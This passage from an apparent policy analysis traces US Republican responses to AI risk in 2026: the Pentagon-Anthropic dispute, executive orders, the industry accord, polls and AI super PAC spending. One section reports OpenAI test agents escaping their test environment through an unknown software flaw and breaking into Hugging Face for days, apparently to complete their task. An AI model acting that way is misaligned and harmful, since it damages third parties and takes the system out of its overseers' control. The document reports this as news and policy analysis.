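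A contract dispute started the fight, but judges have disagreed about what drove the Pentagon's response. On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation as unconstitutional retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. It found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full appeals court would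 probably rehear the case.

The dispute was about whom an AI system should obey, a question a conservative reader had put to AE Studio in 2024. Loss of control was hardly at issue, since both sides assumed that Claude would stay within the limits Anthropic set. A Republican who followed the dispute closely could have become more worried about AI companies without becoming more worried about AI itself.

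### Mythos and the change of mood

In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and gave it only to selected customers, because it was very good at breaking into computer systems. On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power, and many members brought up Mythos.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to pass sensible rules and imagined a day ten years later when "the house is on fire". John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried instead that a model might refuse the military a lethal action on "moral" grounds, a concern similar to the Pentagon's complaint about Claude. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories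 to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms. These remarks come from *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026).

Robert Atkinson, who founded a pro-technology think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he also wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research". The members named Mythos when they expressed alarm. However, a roundtable cannot vote, and Crane's question did not commit him to a bill.

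The White House seemed to change course in early May. Frazier wrote that the debate between those who wanted AI deployed at once and those who wanted extensive testing first had changed "in a matter of days". The New York Times had reported that Trump's team was considering government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then told Fox News that a process like the one for approving drugs might be needed. Chinese and American officials were considering whether to discuss AI at an upcoming meeting.

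Frazier attributed the change to the British test results on Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and to the poor state of American cyber defenses. Both companies' internal tests had agreed with the British results, and both had held back general access. He was inferring the White House's reasons from the timing, but the text of the order Trump eventually signed supports his inference. The populists' letter requesting mandatory approval of powerful models arrived the same month and may have added pressure, though the administration never adopted mandatory approval.

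### The order Trump shelved and then signed

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21. He called off the signing that day, saying he did not want to put America's lead in AI at risk, the newsletter Binary Breakaway reported in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #170* that Sacks and others had intervened to stop it and that the order was probably dead.

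Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credited its revival to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable changes from the May draft. The commerce secretary gained a consulting role, and the government would get up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. Lobbying therefore probably weakened the order as well as delaying it, but accounts of who persuaded Trump to delay the order or to sign it rest on reporting about private conversations.

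The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns many duties to federal agencies but none to AI developers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening government computer systems and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials could share information about software flaws and fix them. They had 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The table shows what happens after that decision.

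| Step | Who acts | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Create the classified test and set the threshold | Federal agencies | Yes |
| Design a framework for working with developers | Federal agencies | Yes |
| Ask whether a new model is covered | Developer | No |
| Give the government access, up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Developer | No |
| Choose those partners together with the government | Developer and agencies | No |
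| Delay or change a model that tests as dangerous | Developer | The order does not mention it |

The order also bars using this section to create any mandatory license or preclearance. A company can ignore the arrangement without breaking any rule, and one that takes part can grant as little as a single day of access, since 30 days is the maximum. OpenAI said it would comply, and the largest developers have good reasons to stay friendly with the government, so the system could still produce useful tests. But it works least well in the most dangerous cases, because a company with an alarming result to hide is the most likely to stay away.

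This design avoids the legal objection Republicans raised against Biden's order, because a president needs no special power to invite companies to cooperate. Trump's order is also much narrower, since it provides for testing only of cyber capabilities, while Biden's reporting rule covered models that might evade human control through deception. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all, saying such "government overreach" would chill speech and innovation.

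Dean Ball did not believe the denial would hold. In a comment quoted by Transformer, he wrote that the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and he objected that the government was keeping the details of a supposedly voluntary system secret. He has a point about secrecy, since outsiders cannot check whether a classified threshold is sensible. His prediction about licensing is more doubtful. A future administration would inherit trained staff and a working test, but it would still need Congress to make the test compulsory.

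Dave Kasten, another policy specialist whom Transformer quoted, thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but worried about companies' internal use of models before release. The order ties early access to a planned release, so a company can run a powerful model on its own computers indefinitely without telling anyone. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government learned of it.

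### The attack on Hugging Face

Five weeks after the signing, an OpenAI test showed how much this gap mattered. The company had lowered its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had been trying to complete their task and had inferred that Hugging Face's resources could help. One security expert described the incident to the Washington Examiner as an attempt to cheat on the test (*Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, 2026).

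The agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, and one of them had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

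The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and OpenAI failed to contain them for days, so the incident was a real, though temporary, failure of control. It is weaker evidence that a model would resist its developer's attempts to regain control. The agents seem to have been pursuing a good score, which can lead to this sort of damage even if a model has no goal of escaping control.

Democrats responded quickly. Greg Casar of Texas called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and complained that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. The White House and the Commerce Department did not answer the Washington Examiner's questions.

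The clearest early response from a Republican was Nathaniel Moran's bill with Ted Lieu. Legislators seldom draft a bill within days, so the attack more likely affected the bill's timing than its contents. Hawley's September investigation of OpenAI is the best-documented case of an AI incident leading a Republican to act, because he cited the breach himself.

The attack also gave some support to Republicans who distrust safety restrictions. When Hugging Face tried to trace the intruder with American AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. A hawk could reasonably conclude that American companies had restricted the defenders more effectively than they had restricted their own agents. This supports giving defenders better access, which the June order encourages. But better access does not address the unreleased model, which OpenAI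 could have tested in the same way while following every part of the order.

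## September to December 2026: the president calls AI risk a hoax

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is unusually specific, but a year without such an attack would not refute it, because it concerns what agents could do.

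The essay followed several days of warnings from Anthropic staff. Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027. Another employee, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei wanted models to keep improving, but more slowly, and said that progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown. *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes all three men.

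Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend. He wrote that capabilities should not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring", whatever the competitive pressure, and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. He was asking for less than the licensing agency he had welcomed in 2023.

About 1,300 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies also signed a joint statement, which Clark printed in full in *Import AI 467*. They included Amodei, as well as senior scientists and co-founders at several of the companies. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

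The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, because the world does not yet have them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so a conservative could support the request without favoring one.

### Trump's posts and his reasons

In Ireland on Sunday, September 13, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day, in a series of posts on Truth Social, he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

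The same day, Trump called Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

Trump argued that America was leading China, that whoever won AI would win overall, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centers. According to Stan (2026), in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*, he also said Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced it. The claim matters because the case for a joint slowdown depends on whether Beijing would take part.

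He also called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history, and complained that Google was building in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centers the week before, but Trump cited nothing from the company about permits. His worry about the economy had some basis, since stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out.

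Trump then asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but it is a better reason to believe them, because executives seldom ask for rules that would ruin their companies unless they think the alternative is worse.

Finally, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The best argument for relying on a strong president is that he can respond to events within hours, while Congress had produced no rules for frontier models in the three years since its first hearings. But he can only respond to what someone has noticed, and in July no president could have ordered a halt to an attack whose source nobody had identified. Such a guardrail also lasts only as long as the president is in office, which should trouble any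 Republican who expects another Democratic president.

Trump's allies had already been saying that the alarm was manufactured. David Sacks, still an influential adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies. Basu thinks Trump also took the warnings personally, because he had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

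### How Republicans responded

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. MS NOW called this "an unusually broad break" with Trump, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Congress had about 270 Republicans, and the network did not poll them all, so the number is weak evidence of how common this view was. It does show that a Republican could disagree with the president on the record, seven weeks before an election, and not be the only one.

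John Kennedy of Louisiana described loss of control as "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like "an independent species" that does not share human values, and "no longer work for us". He had raised a similar fear, more jokingly, at the first Senate hearing in 2023.

The others quoted were less specific. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was "a real thing" and suggested that whoever was telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not consider the concerns a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier". Trump's post had dismissed "all other things bad" along with a takeover, so a Republican could disagree with him while worrying only about cyberattacks or fraud.

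Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Josh Hawley and Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI.

Lawmakers could take the risk seriously without supporting a law to address it. Tillis, who in 2025 cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, told Roll Call that companies should begin with "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate themselves. Congress could then write some of the results into law.

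Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president by saying that the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead within a decade. He said "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" and compared the alarm to other catastrophes that, in his view, the media had promoted before elections. Hubinger's estimate also implies that people will probably survive the decade. But few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, so a danger can be intolerable even when it is well short of certain.

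Other Republicans thought the companies were after money. Ted Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida recalled that businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, which he took to mean they did not want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for their own future security products. All three spoke to Raw Story for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

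Cruz's explanation conflicts with Trump's. Trump said regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, while Cruz said it would protect them from rivals. They are unlikely to both be right unless they meant different rules. Despite his suspicion, Budd also wanted companies to put their engineering effort into safety, but he saw no reason to slow down while China was not slowing down.

### Why leaders scheduled no vote

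On September 15, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI. They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also found new interest in several other bipartisan bills.

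The next evening Kennedy brought a bill requiring a kill switch for rogue AI straight to the Senate floor, where Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul called it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day without hearing from the people in it. He had also opposed the 2025 moratorium, so he was consistent in distrusting federal control over both AI companies and states. Kennedy said afterward that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

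Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. He said companies could choose to slow down, but that Congress could not impose a moratorium on development without losing America's edge over China. The House passed the bill on data centers' electricity costs that same week, so lack of time does not explain its inaction.

Senate leaders gave more procedural reasons. John Thune was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not released it and was unsure it would gain support. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, said no proposal was ready for a vote and other legislation was waiting. Cruz wanted bipartisan agreement before his committee acted, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans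 had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday, the day after Trump's posts.

These reasons were real, since no bill had 60 votes. A vote would also have forced Republicans to choose publicly between the president and a position that many of them thought was more popular than his, and leaders generally try to spare their members such choices before an election. Solender notes that crises sometimes get Congress to act, and that large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, computer chips and guns followed the Capitol riot and the pandemic. But President Biden wanted those laws, whereas in September 2026 the president was denying that there was a crisis.

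### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in the Homeland Security subcommittee he leads, which normally deals with disaster management. Altman declined Hawley's invitation, which OpenAI said had arrived only the previous Friday.

Hawley argued that AI agents are products, so a company that recklessly builds one should be liable if it attacks someone, for example by crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank. He had announced a bill to that effect the day before. The argument fits conservative habits well because it relies on courts and old legal principles and needs no new agency. Liability works best for harm that money can repair. The threat of a large enough lawsuit should make a company more careful, but victims could not be compensated after a catastrophe that destroyed both the company and the courts.

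Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that state laws on negligence and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support such lawsuits. He was more doubtful about criminal law. Hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human beings, and it is hard to prove that a company intended what its AI agents decided to do. His testimony weakens Trump's claim that existing criminal powers are enough. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage even if it was not careless.

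Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, spoke more directly about control. He recommended requiring evaluations while a company is developing a model and using it internally, a period that Trump's June order leaves out. He also wanted companies to preserve models' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces as it works, so that people can trace what an agent did and why. The other witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* Vance had read.

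The Republicans on the subcommittee mostly sounded like the president. Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears but insisted the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and ways to report incidents but emphasized fraud and harm to children. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, doubted Congress could rely on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

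Two days later, Politico described Hawley's "populist push" on AI as exposing a schism among Republicans, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). At his own hearing, though, Hawley was in the minority among Republicans.

### "Super intelligence" and the September accord

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He promised to encourage it and rejected global control of it (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). That ruled out much of what Altman and the employees had asked for.

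A week later Trump made the new name, "super intelligence", official by executive order. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order applies only to federal agencies, but on October 8 Trump wrote that the White House regarded anyone still using the term "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*.

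The change is awkward for anyone trying to regulate superintelligence in the usual sense, because once officials use that word for an ordinary chatbot, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban all AI. The new legal definition could make the problem worse, or it could partly solve it if the adviser kept a separate category for the most capable systems.

Trump signed the order on September 29. The same day, he and Johnson met AI executives at the White House. Johnson had said two weeks earlier that they were "summoning" the companies. Six companies signed an accord with Trump: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should set up. Trump called it "morally binding".

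Vance had said on September 14 that the best way to regulate AI would be a consensus between Congress and the administration. At the signing, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with companies and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

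On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first dates. By December 31, each company has to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. A company that misses the date faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

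With that order of deadlines, companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled the audit standards. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. Still, an outside auditor with real access to a company's models could find problems such as the unmonitored agents of July, and no federal law required companies to have one.

### How the White House came to supervise developers

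Trump's administration began examining frontier models because of cyberattacks, not because it feared an AI takeover. After Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find security flaws, the White House prepared to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the Commerce Department announced agreements in early May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Officials can dismiss AI takeover as science fiction and still want to know in advance if a model can break into banks.

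By September, the July attack and the employees' warnings had made it harder to do nothing, but Trump had ruled out new laws. A voluntary accord let him show that he was in charge without conceding that Congress should act. It also fit what he had posted, since companies that answer to the president rather than to a statute have the guardrail he described.

The legal authority for all this is thin, and mostly consists of the companies' consent.

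| Step in 2026 | What it asks of companies | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Let the Commerce Department test powerful models | Applies only to companies that agreed |
| Executive order, June 2 | Give the government up to 30 days of early access | Voluntary |
| Renaming order, September 29 | Nothing | Binds federal agencies only |
| Accord, September 29 | Adopt controls and audits | Nonbinding |
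| Deadlines, December 3 | Hire auditors by December 31, then set standards and hold board reviews in January | No penalties |

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the renaming order, opens by citing only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws. The accord, like the June order, is voluntary for companies, so it avoids the legal objection to Biden's reporting rule.

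The accord could gain some legal force indirectly. If a company publicly promised an outside audit and then skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the promise as deceptive under the law Ohm described. But the commission would have to choose to bring the case, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a loosely worded promise.

Companies may also find it hard to decline. Anthropic signed the accord four days after an appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of the company as a supply chain risk. Trump boasted in his September posts that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and ABC News reported that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. If that ban kept the model from the public, it went beyond the June order, which excludes mandatory preclearance, and officials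 would have needed another law or Anthropic's cooperation.

The review before a release is only partly an approval process. Companies submit their models voluntarily and can legally release one that tests badly, though a company that depends on the administration's goodwill would be taking a considerable risk by doing so. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for judging the models. Semafor compared this unfavorably with the approval of new medicines and with car safety tests, whose methods are public. It also suggested that the government had little to hide yet, because the science of testing these models was still so immature.

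The strongest argument for this approach is speed. The White House got six companies to accept outside auditors in about two months, which Congress had not managed in three years, and officials can change the arrangement as models change. But free-market conservatives have a reason to prefer a statute. A published rule applies equally to every company, while an official with secret standards and broad discretion can favor the companies he likes.

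In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Closer contact could get an alarming test result to the president quickly, but it could also let political staff bury the result or use it against a company they disliked. Hawley had said in September that he was glad the administration was testing models informally, but he wanted Congress to "firm it up" so that the testing would continue.

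## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance on AI risk the least popular position in America, referring to the country as a whole. But a Republican senator has more reason to care about Republican voters, who choose the party's nominees. Polls show that most Republican voters want rules for AI. It is less clear that they fear losing control of it, and there is little sign that many base their vote on the issue.

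### What voters think of AI

In January 2026, the research firm Public First (not the super PAC of the same name) surveyed 2,014 Americans for the Financial Times. According to Calcalist's *Trump’s AI embrace faces backlash from his own base*, 78% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats believed government should regulate AI, and 64% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats were somewhat or very concerned about its development.

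If the sample included about 650 people from each party, chance alone could easily produce a four-point gap between them. The parties were about equally willing to see regulation, and the three-point difference may be due to chance. Republicans were somewhat less worried than Democrats, and that 11-point gap is almost certainly real.

"Regulation" can mean very different policies, though. A parent who wants age limits on chatbots and an engineer who wants government approval for every frontier model would both say yes. The figure also does not show what people would give up for regulation. Republican leaders mainly object that rules would help China catch up, and a voter who favors regulation in general might change his mind after hearing that.

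The Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* used these figures to show that AI was unpopular in both parties. In Pew's earlier surveys, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats.

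Neither survey measures fear of catastrophe separately. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023 came closer, with a question about whether AI could threaten the future of humanity. 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that it could, compared with 60% of Biden voters. Evangelical Christians were also more likely than others to agree strongly. People can agree that AI could threaten humanity without expecting it to, but the result shows that this concern was not mainly a Democratic one, even in 2023.

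| Survey | Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten humanity | 70% (Trump voters) | 60% (Biden voters) |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Public First, January 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned about AI's development | 64% | 75% |
| Public First, January 2026 | Government should regulate AI | 78% | 81% |

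Republicans may have gone from being the more worried party to the less worried one as Trump allied himself with the AI industry. The first three rows of the table fit that trend, but they are weak evidence for it because the three pollsters asked different questions.

Voters express strong views on children, jobs and data centers when pollsters ask about particular harms. Calcalist cites an Institute for Family Studies survey in which about four in five voters in Republican-led states wanted technology companies held accountable for harm to children. GZERO Media cites polling in which 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce overall employment. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI and seven in ten opposed building data centers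 in their communities. People with these worries would probably welcome a law on AI, though the law they have in mind might deal with chatbots or electricity bills.

CNN published its poll ten days after Trump called AI risk a hoax. The poll can't show whether he changed Republicans' minds, because the figures cover Americans of all parties, and the January survey, which did report results by party, asked a different question. Measuring his effect would require asking Republicans, ideally the same ones, the same question shortly before and after his comment on September 14.

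AI also has to compete with voters' other concerns. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, expected it to be "background music" in the 2026 elections, making people more anxious about prices and jobs without dominating any campaign. Electricity was the obvious example. GZERO Media reported that prices rose 6.9% in 2025 and that data centers accounted for about 40% of the growth in demand. Voters angry about their power bills might vote against the party in power without connecting the bills to AI.

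Brad Littlejohn, a conservative critic of the AI industry, told the Financial Times that his fellow Republicans looked close to AI companies. He warned that a Democrat who built a campaign on the issue could "wipe the floor" with a Republican opponent.

### How much a party leader can change

Experiments on other issues give some idea of what Trump's posts could do. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope chose several policies on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions. They told some respondents that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told was his. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so.

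If public opinion on AI works the same way, a Trump post calling the danger a hoax will make many Republicans less likely to say they are worried. A warning from him would have the opposite effect, so advocates have good reason to keep trying to persuade him.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether people are still persuaded by a message when they know their party's leader disagrees with it. The experiment had 4,531 participants and covered 24 policy issues. Participants saw a persuasive message, a statement that Trump or Biden took the opposite view, both, or neither. The leaders' positions often had more influence than the messages did, but the messages were about as persuasive whether or not participants had been told that their own party's leader disagreed.

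This result counts against part of the case for engaging conservatives early. AE Studio and others worried that once AI safety became a Democratic cause, evidence would change fewer Republican minds. In this experiment, evidence still persuaded participants, but the leader's opinion moved them in the opposite direction. Reading about the July attack on Hugging Face may increase a Republican's worry by the usual amount, yet he may end up less worried than before because he has also read the president's posts.

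Neither experiment was designed to test attitudes to AI, let alone loss of control. Both measured opinions shortly after a single message, while a real political fight can go on for years and change which news people see. Neither shows that conservatives trust a warning about AI more when a conservative delivers it. A researcher could test that by giving Republicans the same warning about loss of control and randomly varying whether the speaker is a conservative, a progressive or an AI company executive.

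Officials have divided by party more clearly than voters have, at least on data centers. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Rouhandeh reports that overall results were mixed within both parties, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

### The two networks

Most of the $200 million that AI companies and investors pledged to political committees in August 2025 was meant to elect candidates who favored light regulation. The largest committee was Leading the Future, which wants a single set of national rules to override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). Meta backed separate committees, as Axios' *The AI influence network's power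 players* (2026) describes.

Leading the Future spends through one committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two groups share a strategist. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

WIRED put the group's launch funds at about $100 million (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But the group had raised only a little over $50 million by the end of 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so much of the launch figure must have been money that donors had promised but not yet given.

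A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, run it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and was then its only disclosed donor. Dario Amodei later gave the network $1 million himself. Anthropic has also given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026).

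Stewart leads the network's Republican committee, Defending Our Values, which is the clearest attempt to build campaign support for conservatives who want AI safeguards. In mid-July it had nearly $315,000 on hand, while its opponent Leading the Future had about $31 million for candidates of both parties, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Defending Our Values could get more money from its parent organization and evidently did, since it spent far more than $315,000 that autumn.

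The table shows what each network had spent by July, from figures collected by Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's newsletter.

| Spending by July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $98,000 |
| Opposing Democrats | $8 million | $0 |

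In these figures, Public First had spent more on Democrats than on Republicans, but most of its Democratic money went to Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman. Excluding him, it had spent more on Republicans.

### The Bores race and the Republican primaries

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, before running for Congress in Manhattan. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary and that Public First spent roughly $15 million to support him. Estimates of Public First's spending vary, and Fortune (2026) put all spending by pro-safety AI groups at $19 million.

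Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote and had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated the candidate it targeted, but the seat was still likely to go to someone who wanted rules for AI. In an article reposted by Encode AI, an advocacy group, Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" for his network and a "strategic victory" for the safety lobby. He argued that the campaign had shown the movement could raise money and had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had an interest in presenting a $15 million loss favorably, but OpenAI had begun supporting stricter AI bills by then.

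By July 9, neither Leading the Future nor Public First Action had lost a Republican primary in which it supported a candidate. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries, two were still waiting, and only the Democrat Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, according to a CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

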